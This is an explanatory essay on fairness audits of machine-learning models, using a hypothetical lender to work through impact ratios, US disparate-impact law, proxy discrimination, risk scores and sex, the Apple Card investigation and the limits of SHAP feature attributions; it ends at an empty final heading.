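# Fairness auditing of machine-learning models: what audits can and cannot establish

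## What a fairness audit examines and what it claims

In a fairness audit, an auditor tries to find out whether a machine-learning model that scores, ranks or selects people treats different groups fairly. Lenders use such models to decide who gets credit, and employers use them to decide whom to interview. The auditor compares people by a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or an ethical standard restricts unequal treatment. The auditor then reports the result to the company that uses the model, to a regulator or to the public.

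Auditing is much older than machine learning. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes it as the systematic assessment of an organisation, system or process, and compares AI audits to financial audits and to safety and emissions checks on cars. A few laws now require AI audits, including New York City's law on hiring software, which took effect in 2023. Car emissions are measured in an agreed unit, but fairness has several exact definitions that conflict with one another.

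### The model and the people around it

A model's inputs are facts about a person. For a loan, these might be income, existing debts and repayment history. The model uses them to compute a score, usually an estimate of how likely some outcome is, such as repayment. To turn the score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, and only people who score above it get the loan.

More than one organisation may carry out these steps. The provider builds the model, and the deployer uses it on real people and often picks the threshold. A bank that buys a credit score from a software company is only a deployer, while a bank that trains its own model is both. An auditor needs to know each organisation's role, because a provider can explain how it built the score but may not know what threshold its customers use.

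Auditors differ mainly in who pays them. An internal auditor works for the organisation under audit. A commissioned auditor is an outsider whom the organisation hires, usually under a contract that sets what they may examine. An independent auditor, such as a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit group, takes no money from the organisation. (These terms are not used consistently. The "independent auditor" required by New York's law is one whom the employer hires.) Independent auditors tend to have less access. Some work without telling the company, as Cen and Alur point out, and see little more than a customer would.

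### A lender and two groups of applicants

Suppose a hypothetical lender uses a model that sorts credit records into strong and weak, approves everyone with a strong record and refuses everyone else. One thousand people apply from each of two groups, and the model is not given an applicant's group. In group 1, 600 of the applicants would repay a loan, and in group 2, 400 would. In both groups, 80% of the people who would repay have a strong record, and so do 20% of the people who would not.

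| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Would not repay | 400 | 600 |
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 320 |
| Approved, would not repay | 80 | 120 |
| Refused, would repay | 120 | 80 |
| Refused, would not repay | 320 | 480 |
| **All approved** | **560** | **440** |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts. Here that outcome is repayment, and the base rate is 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, which is 56% in group 1 and 44% in group 2. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group 2, that is 0.44 / 0.56, or 0.786.

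The gap in approvals comes from the difference in base rates. If *b* is a group's base rate, its selection rate is 0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*), or 0.2 + 0.6*b*. A 20-percentage-point gap in base rates therefore produces a 12-point gap in approvals, even if the two groups differ in no other way.

No real lender could fill in the whole table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In the example, the auditor knows this, so if two people still disagree about whether the lender is fair, missing data cannot be the reason.

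### The four-fifths rule and the law

Whether 0.786 is low depends on the benchmark. The best-known benchmark is the four-fifths rule from US employment regulation, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Under this rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is just below that threshold and would be exactly 0.8 with eight more approvals in group 2.

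The guidelines allow exceptions to the threshold. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged people in one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on only a few cases, or if a recruiting drive brought in an unusual set of applicants.

A low impact ratio is also only the first step in a legal argument. US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of their group, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. A low ratio is evidence of the disadvantage, but it doesn't show whether the practice is justified. To justify a procedure under the employment guidelines, the employer must validate it by showing that it measures something that matters for the job, for example with data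 on how people later performed. If two procedures serve the employer about equally well, the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

Those guidelines cover hiring, so a lender that uses the four-fifths rule is borrowing it from employment law. The rule's future is also in doubt because the EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to a July update from the law firm Seyfarth, *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). The proposal has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Even if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines, disparate impact would remain part of employment law because Congress wrote it into Title VII, the employment discrimination statute, which an agency cannot repeal.

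The change has gone further in credit. On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule that removed the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule also states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that disparate impact still applies to home loans under the Fair Housing Act and that the federal rule does not change state laws. An impact ratio of 0.786 could therefore expose a mortgage lender to a federal claim that a credit card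 company would not face.

Both sides have gone to court. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the federal rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Mortgage lenders want a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule. They argue that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The invented lender would face the same difficulty if it raised its impact ratio by approving some weak records in group 2 only, because it would then be treating people differently based on their group.

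### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. With the lender, that would mean submitting made-up applications and noting which ones are approved. At a second level of access, the auditor can also see the deployer's records of who applied, the model's inputs and the resulting decisions. Ideally, these records include each person's group and what happened afterwards. An auditor with full access can examine the model's internal workings and the data and procedure used to produce it.

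More access lets an auditor establish different kinds of facts. An auditor who can only query the lender's model needs just a few test applications to learn that it approves people with strong records and refuses people with weak ones. But no number of queries will reveal the ratio of 0.786, because it depends on how many people in each group have strong records. The auditor could calculate the ratio from decision records if they included each applicant's group. This lender does not see group membership, so the auditor would have to get it from another source.

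The training data alone also does not determine how a model behaves. The same data can yield many different models, depending on the developer's choices, and Cen and Alur note that these models may differ substantially in accuracy and fairness. The training procedure alone does not determine a model's behavior either. They conclude that an auditor needs, at a minimum, to be able to query the finished model, which they compare to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. They also concede that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

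Others think the minimum is too low. In an earlier version of the argument, Cen and Alur's *AI Auditing and the Access Question* lists objections from Casper and colleagues: black-box queries give a poor picture of the whole system, they do not let the auditor study its parts separately, simple tests can mislead, and an auditor who finds a problem this way can offer little help in fixing it.

Some experimental evidence now suggests that who is right depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained neural networks to act as auditors. Each simulated auditor had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups, from 4 to 100 queries. For all but the smaller simulated auditors, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04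 to 0.10. Access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The researchers' explanation is that the gap is calculated from the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

In a second experiment, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions caught this no better than chance, no matter how many queries it made. An auditor who could see the model's internals did much better. The classifiers had five inputs each, and I don't expect the exact numbers to hold for a bank's system. But the reasoning should carry over, and it undercuts the claim in Cen and Alur that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. They match if the answers come from the system that the deployer uses.

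### What a finding has to name

"The lender's model has an impact ratio of 0.786" is an incomplete finding. It gives the measure but not the model version, population, period, threshold or uncertainty, each of which can change the number or what it means.

Population matters most in this example. Suppose the lender advertises in group 2 and attracts 200 more applicants, all of whom would repay. Of these, 160 have strong records, so the lender now approves 600 of 1,200 people in the group, or 50%. The impact ratio rises to 0.893, above four-fifths, although the model has not changed. The employment guidelines warn about unusual applicant pools like this one. Auditing a different period can also change the result, since a recession changes who applies and who can repay.

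Changing the threshold can change the ratio just as easily. If the lender also accepted weak records, it would approve everybody and the ratio would be 1. The same decisions can be reported as a gap of 12 percentage points in approvals or as a refusal rate 1.27 times as high in group 2, so the choice of measure changes the impression but not the facts. If a provider retrains its model, the old finding does not automatically apply to the new version.

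If the 2,000 applicants are everyone who applied that year, the ratio has no sampling error. If they are a random sample from a much larger stream of applicants, a standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.72 to 0.86, which includes the four-fifths threshold.

The auditor should also state where the model sits in the wider process. A loan officer may overrule it, or a screening step may have turned people away before the model scored them. An assessment under the EEOC guidelines starts with the whole selection process and generally turns to its parts only if the whole shows adverse impact. A complete finding about the lender might read, "Among all 2,000 people who applied in 2025, version 3 of the model, approving only strong records and with no human review, produced an impact ratio of 0.786 for group 2."

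### Four kinds of claim

That sentence describes past decisions. Checking it requires the records and each applicant's group, and if the records are complete, there is little to dispute. It gives no information about next year's decisions or why the gap arose.

An explanation is a claim about how the model reaches its decisions. In this example, the lender approves fewer people in group 2 because fewer of them have strong records, and the model uses no other input. With hundreds of inputs, an explanation is much harder to find and much easier to get wrong. Even a correct explanation of a gap doesn't justify it. It leaves open why fewer people in group 2 have strong records and whether the record deserves so much weight.

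Auditors often want to draw conclusions about people outside the audit set (the cases on which they observed the model's answers). To estimate a result for that wider population, they need a sample that resembles it and a margin of error. They also need to decide what to presume until the evidence shows otherwise. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. With the interval of 0.72 to 0.86, the auditor can reject neither the presumption that the true ratio is at least 0.8 nor the presumption that it is below 0.8, so the conclusion depends on which one the auditor starts with.

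The strongest claim is a guarantee, in which the auditor proves, or shows at a stated error rate, that a specified model has a specified property on a specified population. The lender's rule allows one such proof without any data. The model uses only the credit record, so any two possible applicants with the same record get the same decision, whatever their groups. This proof guarantees nothing about approval rates across groups, because the impact ratio could still be 0.786, 0.893 or almost any other value.

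The lender can be fair by some measures and unfair by others. It can apply one rule to everybody without seeing anybody's group, and approve 80% of the people who would repay in each group, while still approving 56% of all applicants from one group and 44% from the other.

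## Whether a model depends on a protected attribute

People who argue about fairness use the word "depend" in at least four senses, and the sense chosen determines whether the invented lender's decisions depend on group.

### Four senses of dependence

In the simplest sense, a model depends on a protected attribute if the attribute is one of its *inputs*. An auditor can usually check this by reading the list of inputs.

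An attribute has *influence* if changing it, while every other input stays fixed, would change the output for at least one possible person. Formally, *f*(*x*, *a*) ≠ *f*(*x*, *a′*) for some *x*, *a* and *a′*, where *f* is the model, *a* and *a′* are two values of the attribute, and *x* is all the other inputs. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) uses this definition. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) uses the term "anti-classification" for the rule that protected attributes must have no influence.

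*Association* depends on both the model and the population. It exists when one group gets a given output more often than another, as happens with the lender's approvals.

An attribute can also affect the output through a *causal path*, a chain of causes that may run outside the program. If landlords turn away members of group 2, then group membership affects where people live, and therefore the output of a model that scores postcodes. Association alone does not prove that such a path exists. Suppose people who grow up in a certain district tend to adopt its main religion and stay there. Decisions based on postcode would then be associated with religion, even though religion has no effect on where anyone lives. To tell these situations apart, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what affects what.

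Input, influence and association do not always occur together, even in simple cases. The table uses the 2,000 applicants from the lending example, and its last row adds a lender that considers only where applicants live.

| Rule | Group is an input | Changing group can change the decision | Approved, group 1 | Approved, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong records, without seeing group | No | No | 56% | 44% |
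| Approve strong records, receiving group but ignoring it | Yes | No | 56% | 44% |
| Approve strong records in group 1 and weak records in group 2 | Yes | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Approve everyone in the north of the city | No | No | 90% | 10% |

If a lender approves applicants with strong records in group 1 and weak records in group 2, the impact ratio is exactly 1, because group 1 has 560 strong records and group 2 has 560 weak ones. But changing an applicant's group would reverse every decision. In group 2, the lender would turn away 320 people who would repay and lend to 480 who would not.

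An auditor with black-box access to a model that takes group as an input can prove that group influences its decisions by finding two made-up applications that differ only in group and get different decisions. Proving that group has no influence is harder, because the model might use group only for some applicants, such as those over 70, and a few hundred queries could easily miss this. The auditor would have to try every combination of inputs or read the code.

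### A lender that looks only at postcodes

The lender in the table's last row approves all applicants from the north of a city and none from the south. Of the 1,000 applicants in group 1, 900 live in the north, compared with 100 of the 1,000 in group 2. The gap in approval rates is 80 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.11.

An applicant's group doesn't affect the decision here, since two neighbours always get the same one, whatever their groups. But anyone who knows an applicant's postcode can guess their group correctly nine times out of ten. The postcode is a proxy, an input that carries information about a protected attribute.

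*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes redlining, in which some banks, intentionally or not, systematically denied loans and services to certain racial groups based on where they lived. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank can also shut out creditworthy minority applicants by scoring people on their neighbourhood and ignoring their income and credit history.

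### Deleting the attribute

The simplest way to try to make a model fair is to delete the protected attribute from its inputs, an approach often called "fairness through unawareness". Few researchers favour this approach, according to Tschantz's *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022), because a model can effectively recreate the attribute from the remaining inputs.

Grabowicz and colleagues show how this happens with a simple formula for a loan's interest rate. A discriminating clerk charges β₀ − *x*₁ − *z*, where β₀ is a base rate, *x*₁ is the applicant's relative salary and *z* is race, coded as positive for white applicants and negative for others. The clerk ignores the zip code, *x*₂. A developer then trains a model on the clerk's decisions but leaves out race. If salary is unrelated to race and zip code, and the variables are on a common scale, the model learns β₀ − *x*₁ − *rx*₂, where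 *r* is the correlation between race and zip code.

In the city above, the correlation between group and living in the north is 0.8, so the formula implies that deleting race would shrink the average gap in interest rates to *r*², or 64%, of the gap the clerk created. The remaining discrimination would come through location, which the clerk had never used.

The problem comes from the decisions that the model learned to imitate. If the clerk had set rates by salary alone, the zip code would not have improved the model's predictions, and the model would have given it no weight. But an accurate record of repayment can cause the same shift if one group repays more often than the remaining inputs predict.

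Even when a model receives the protected attribute, a proxy may contribute more to unfairness. In *Attributing Fair Decisions with Attention Interventions* (2021), Mehrabi, Gupta and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with the same 90% and 10% split between a protected attribute and a correlated input, and made the outcome depend only on the correlated input. Their method switches off one input at a time and measures how much the gap between groups changes. They report that in some scenarios proxies contributed more than the protected attribute did, so an auditor who checked only the protected attribute could miss most of the unfairness.

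It is rarely practical to delete every proxy as well. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that nearly all commonly used inputs correlate at least partly with group membership. Some strongly correlated inputs, such as education in hiring, may also be legitimate grounds for a decision.

### When a model uses a proxy

Saying that zip code is a proxy for race in lending is a claim about correlation, whereas saying that a credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race is a claim about what the program does. Tschantz separates a proxy's capacity (how accurately it can recreate the protected attribute) from its use (whether its value helps produce the output). Capacity alone is weak grounds for criticizing a model, because so many features have some of it that an auditor could go "proxy fishing" and find fault with almost any model.

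Datta and colleagues devised a test based on capacity and use. They split a program into an intermediate computation and everything that follows it. The program has proxy use if the result of some intermediate computation is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final output.

Their examples involve a bank and four zip codes, two mainly white and two mainly black. Lending only in the two white areas is proxy use of race, but lending in one white area and one black area is not. In the second case, the zip code could still reveal an applicant's race, but the program only checks whether the applicant lives in one of the two chosen areas, and the result is unrelated to race.

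A dishonest bank could also hide its use of a proxy. Suppose half the people in each area want a loan, and the bank makes offers to people in the white areas who want one and to people in the black areas who don't. Half of each racial group gets an offer, so an auditor who compared offer rates would find no difference. But the program still sorts people into white and black areas, which affects who gets an offer, and an auditor who can read the code can find that step.

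The test depends on how a program is written, so two programs that always make the same decisions can get different results. This problem is hard to avoid. A companion paper on privacy, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), proves that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four properties that seem reasonable at once. One is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of race should still count as proxy use. Another is that adding an input the model ignores should make no difference.

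Perfect proxies are rare, so Datta and colleagues also measure how strong a proxy is. For a proxy *X* and a protected attribute *Z*, the strength is

1 − [*H*(*X* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The strength is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if each determines the other. They measure influence as the chance that a decision changes when the intermediate result for one randomly chosen person replaces the result for another.

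The influence is 0.5 for both lenders, but the strength is 0.36 for the postcode lender and only 0.005 for the original lender, which approves applicants with strong credit records. An auditor who required a strength of at least 0.1 would flag the postcode and clear the credit record, even though using the credit record produces an impact ratio below four-fifths. A search for proxies can therefore miss a disparity that might matter legally.

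Other definitions depend on why the model uses the input. Under one from Prince and Schwarcz, included in Tschantz's survey, proxy discrimination occurs when a model uses an input because of its link to the protected attribute. Using a credit record that predicts repayment equally well within each group would not count. These definitions don't determine whether a particular use is acceptable. Datta and colleagues leave that judgement to people, partly because the law excuses some uses on grounds of business necessity.

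### The argument that a blind model cannot discriminate

A company might defend its model by saying, "The model doesn't receive race as an input, so race can't change its output. It therefore doesn't treat people differently because of race, so it doesn't discriminate."

An auditor can check that a model doesn't receive an applicant's race, but a loan officer who meets the applicant may still learn their race and overrule the model.

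If a model never receives race as an input, changing race alone can't change its output.

A rule that doesn't mention race can still be used to treat people differently because of race. Literacy tests, for example, disenfranchised African Americans until the 1960s, as Corbett-Davies and Goel note. Somebody at the postcode lender could likewise have chosen the north of the city in order to exclude group 2. Legal definitions of a proxy tend to depend on that kind of intent, which code may not reveal, because a manager who wanted to exclude group 2 could write the same rule as one who simply had an office in the north.

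To conclude from equal treatment that there is no discrimination, the company must also assume that unequal treatment is the only form of discrimination. US courts have rejected that assumption wherever disparate impact applies. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement sharply limited how many black employees were eligible and had little relation to job performance. The employer's motive was irrelevant. In federal credit law, however, the CFPB's 2026 rule has made the assumption much more accurate for loans other than mortgages.

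Inspecting the model is still worthwhile. If an auditor finds race among the inputs and shows that changing it changes decisions, that is direct evidence of disparate treatment, because the company has explicitly used race. If the auditor shows that race has no influence, the company can answer the charge that it explicitly used race, but it still has to explain why it chose its other inputs and what effect they have.

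### Sex and the risk of reoffending

Using a protected attribute is not always unfair. Courts and prisons in the United States use risk scores to estimate who will reoffend, and a score that ignores sex tends to overstate the risk for women.

COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, scores defendants from 1 to 10. Corbett-Davies and Goel compared sex-neutral COMPAS scores with whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, later reoffended. Fewer than 50% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score. Women with a score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, and this two-point difference persisted across the range of scores. A judge who detained everyone above a fixed score would therefore jail some women while releasing men who posed a higher risk.

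Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found the same pattern in a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders. Their results appear in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. The federal tool they tested also omits sex. Among offenders it rates "moderate risk", the chance of reoffending was 37% for women and 52% for men.

The tool is wrong mainly about women because most offenders are men. If men make up seven-eighths of the people in that range, the combined rate is about 50%. A sex-blind score would overstate women's risk by 13 percentage points and understate men's by 2. Adding sex would correct both estimates, lowering each woman's estimated risk by far more than it raised each man's.

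The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted an argument of this kind in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court held that the use of gender "promotes accuracy" and did not violate his right to due process, according to the opinion on FindLaw. It did not decide whether the use of gender violated equal protection, because Loomis had not argued that it did. He cited *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that set a higher minimum age for men than for women to buy low-alcohol beer. Oklahoma had also defended its law with statistics, which the Court dismissed as "loose-fitting generalities".

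The disagreement is about what fairness to the individual requires. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that fairness means treating people who pose similar risks alike, which requires the most accurate estimate available. Someone who objects to the use of sex can accept all their numbers and still argue that a man should not spend longer in jail because other men reoffend. The accuracy argument is stronger when a tool is used only to decide who gets help or supervision, since the estimate is not then used to punish anyone.

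Including sex also doesn't correct errors that involve other attributes. The federal prison system's tool, PATTERN, has separate versions for men and women. In the cohort released in fiscal year 2019, 46.8% of men and 31.4% of women were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years. But the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) found that both versions still overpredict general reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. If accuracy alone justified using sex, it would seem to justify using race here too, which few people want.

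Public support for letting models use sex is also low. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 234 people in the United States with at least some experience of online studies and a bachelor's degree. Only 17.5% would let a tool that predicts reoffending use sex and 6% would let it use race, compared with 91.5% for criminal history.

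The researchers also showed participants 14 pairs of defendants with similar criminal histories but opposite predictions, and asked whether the difference was fair. Some participants saw only criminal histories, while others also saw race, sex or age. Participants called the difference fair 54.0% of the time with no demographic information, 54.2% with sex and 55.9% with race, and these rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an auditor looking for similar defendants to compare should consider sex and ignore race, but the ratings alone do not support treating the two differently.

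### The Apple Card investigation

US law forbids lenders, unlike prisons, to consider sex, even if doing so would make their predictions more accurate. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times as high as his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

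The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank behind Apple Card had discriminated against women. Its staff reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed applicants who had complained, and ran a regression analysis on data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) concludes that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The department found no evidence of intentional discrimination and no disparate-impact violation.

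The bank could also explain its decision on each person who complained to the department, citing factors such as credit scores, debt, income and missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. Because a husband and wife can differ in much more than sex, even a 20-fold difference in their credit limits doesn't show that sex had any influence.

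The main finding concerns association among people with equivalent credit characteristics, so it doesn't establish whether women received lower limits on average. It also depends heavily on which characteristics are chosen. The postcode lender, for example, approves both groups at the same rate within each postcode, so a regression that adjusted for postcode would find no gap. The department did not publish the variables in its regression, the size of any remaining difference or how it determined applicants' sex, so outsiders can't check how much of a gap the adjustment might have removed.

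The New York State Department of Financial Services acknowledged the limits of its finding. It wrote that lawful inputs such as income and credit history often reflect past racial and gender discrimination, and that a lender can pass on the effects even if it considers nothing else. Credit records can mislead, for example, because payday lenders typically don't report loans that borrowers pay off, while unpaid ones frequently appear on credit reports. Borrowers who rely on these loans because mainstream banks are scarce where they live can damage their credit record by missing payments but do little to improve it by making them.

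## What feature attributions say about fairness

A credit model with hundreds of inputs may be too complicated for a person to follow. Feature attribution methods are meant to explain such a model by splitting its output into contributions from each input. For one applicant, a steady income might contribute +0.2 and a missed payment −0.1.

A model can treat groups very differently even when race or sex gets almost no credit, and this can happen with only two inputs. A company could present these amounts as evidence of fairness, but they wouldn't prove that its model treats groups similarly.

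### How the Shapley value divides credit

The most popular attributions use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Suppose a shop earns $100 a day when Ana works alone, $60 when Ben works alone, $200 when both work and nothing when neither does. Ana adds $100 if she arrives first and $140 if she arrives after Ben, so her Shapley value is the average, $120. Ben's is $80, and the two values add up to the full $200.

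With more people, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive. If *v*(*S*) is what a team *S* earns, and there are *d* people in all, the Shapley value of person *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ ( |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ) × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every team *S* that does not include *i*. The square bracket is what *i* adds by joining that team. The fraction in front is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

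In a model explanation, the inputs replace the workers, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are present. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so software such as SHAP, the best-known package, usually relies on approximations or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

The harder problem is deciding what "absent" means. A model that takes income as an input can't run without a value for it, so the software has to fill one in. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline such as zero, but the attribution can then depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a man's sex receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1, although the two models make identical predictions.

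Most software instead averages the output over many replacement values, in one of two ways:

- The interventional version draws the absent inputs from the whole population, ignoring the inputs that are present: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest)]. Chen and colleagues call this version "marginal".
- The conditional version draws them only from people who match on the inputs that are present: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x*_S, *X*_rest) | *X*_S = *x*_S].

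Suppose an applicant lives in the north of the city and the software has to fill in their group. The interventional version draws a group from all the city's residents, while the conditional version draws one only from residents of the north. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the two versions give the same result only when the inputs are independent, and a proxy is by definition not independent of the protected attribute.

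### Three models that treat everyone alike

Let *A* be an applicant's group and *Z* their postcode, each coded 0 or 1. Suppose that in one city's records *A* and *Z* are always equal, and both are 1 in half the records. Consider three models, *f*₁ = *A*, *f*₂ = *Z* and *f*₃ = (*A* + *Z*)/2. For each person in the records, all three models give the same output, and the average output is 0.5.

For a person with *A* = *Z* = 1, the model *f*₂, which never uses *A*, outputs 1. In the interventional version, *A* gets 0 credit because filling it in changes nothing, whether or not *Z* is already present. In the conditional version, if *Z* is not yet present, knowing that *A* = 1 implies that *Z* = 1, which raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. If *Z* is already present, *A* adds nothing. *A* therefore gets 0.25 credit, the average of 0.5 and 0.

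| Model | Interventional credit to *A* | Conditional credit to *A* | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*₁ = *A* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| *f*₂ = *Z* | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| *f*₃ = (*A* + *Z*)/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

All three models output 1 for everyone in one group and 0 for everyone in the other, the largest possible gap. Yet under *f*₂ the protected attribute has an interventional attribution of zero, so an attribution of zero does not limit how large the disparity can be.

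Small conditional credit for *A* is not reassuring either. If a developer added eight more inputs that coincided with *A* and *Z*, the ten inputs would split the same 0.5 equally, and *A* would get only 0.05.

The conditional version also can't show whether a model uses the protected attribute. Suppose the original lender, which approves applicants with strong credit records, passed each applicant's group to a model that ignored it. For a group 1 applicant with a strong record, the conditional version would assign 0.47 to the record and 0.03 to group membership. For a group 2 applicant with the same record, it would assign 0.53 to the record and −0.03 to group membership. The interventional version would assign zero to group membership in both cases.

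Researchers disagree about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a copied input much like this one to argue for the interventional version. They reason that a program's inputs cause its output, so what matters is what happens when somebody changes an input, however the inputs are related in the outside world. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite view for risk management because the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. To explain *f*₃, for example, it needs the output for people with *A* = 1 and *Z* = 0, and there are none.

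*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that neither the interventional nor the conditional version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. The interventional version is better for auditors who want to measure influence, because it always gives zero credit to an input the model doesn't use. Nonzero credit therefore shows that the attribute affects the model's output for at least some inputs, but zero credit doesn't rule out influence, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. The conditional version mixes an attribute's influence with its association with other inputs. Neither version measures the gap in outcomes needed to support a disparate-impact claim.

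The same training data could also produce *f*₁ on one run and *f*₂ on the next, since they fit the records equally well. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a proxy and an ordinary input are strongly correlated and about equally useful, ranking them by SHAP on a single trained model is about as reliable as a coin flip. Zip code might rank third in one model and eighth after retraining with a different random seed. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions. The combined ranking is a more stable description of the training procedure, but it may not describe the one model a lender uses to make decisions.

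The gap between credit and outcomes also appears in real data. *FairLint-DL* (2026) reports a test on Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, but the impact ratio across racial groups was 0.564. The model probably picked up race through correlated inputs.

### Dividing up the gap itself

Feature attributions can explain a disparity between groups directly. *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning* (Begley, Schwedes and colleagues, 2020) divides the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' selection rates, among a model's inputs. In effect, the method averages each input's usual attribution within each group and subtracts one average from the other.

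For the original lender, a strong credit record gets an attribution of 0.5 and a weak one gets −0.5. Since 56% of group 1 have strong records, the average attribution is 0.06 in group 1, and it is −0.06 in group 2. The difference of 0.12 equals the lender's 12-point gap in approvals, so the whole gap is attributed to the credit record. Under *f*₂, the whole gap of 1 would be attributed to the postcode.

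The credit given to each feature must add up to the gap, whatever the model. Begley and colleagues showed why this matters by comparing two models trained on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. In the second model, sex had no influence and its credit was zero. But the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of the test cases, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The credit had moved to marital status and to "relationship", which records a person's role in the household. An auditor who looked only at the credit for sex would have seen a great improvement, even though the gap had barely changed.

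However, an auditor can already get the total by subtracting one selection rate from the other. The method adds the division of that total among inputs, which still depends on how the software fills in absent values. In the three-model example, the conditional version would assign half the gap to *A* and half to *Z* every time. An auditor also can't use the division to determine whether an input is a legitimate reason for a decision. In the Adult experiment, marital status contributed more than any other input to the original model's accuracy and was also a major contributor to the gap.

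A total difference of zero can also hide different treatment. One lender in the previous section approved strong records in group 1 and weak records in group 2, so 56% of each group got a loan. The average credit for record would be the same in both groups, as would the average credit for group, even though the lender applied opposite rules to the two groups.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes a stricter test that compares the whole distribution of attributions in each group. The auditor trains a second model to predict people's group from their attributions, and if it beats chance, the first model is not treating the groups equally. This test would find many differences that averages conceal, but it would still pass the lender with opposite rules. Under the interventional version, everybody the lender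 approves gets 0.22 for their record and 0.22 for their group, and everybody it refuses gets −0.28 for each. The two groups have the same approval rate, so their attributions are distributed identically. The auditor can detect the problem here from the attribution to group itself, which is nonzero for everyone.

### Flat lines and opposite effects

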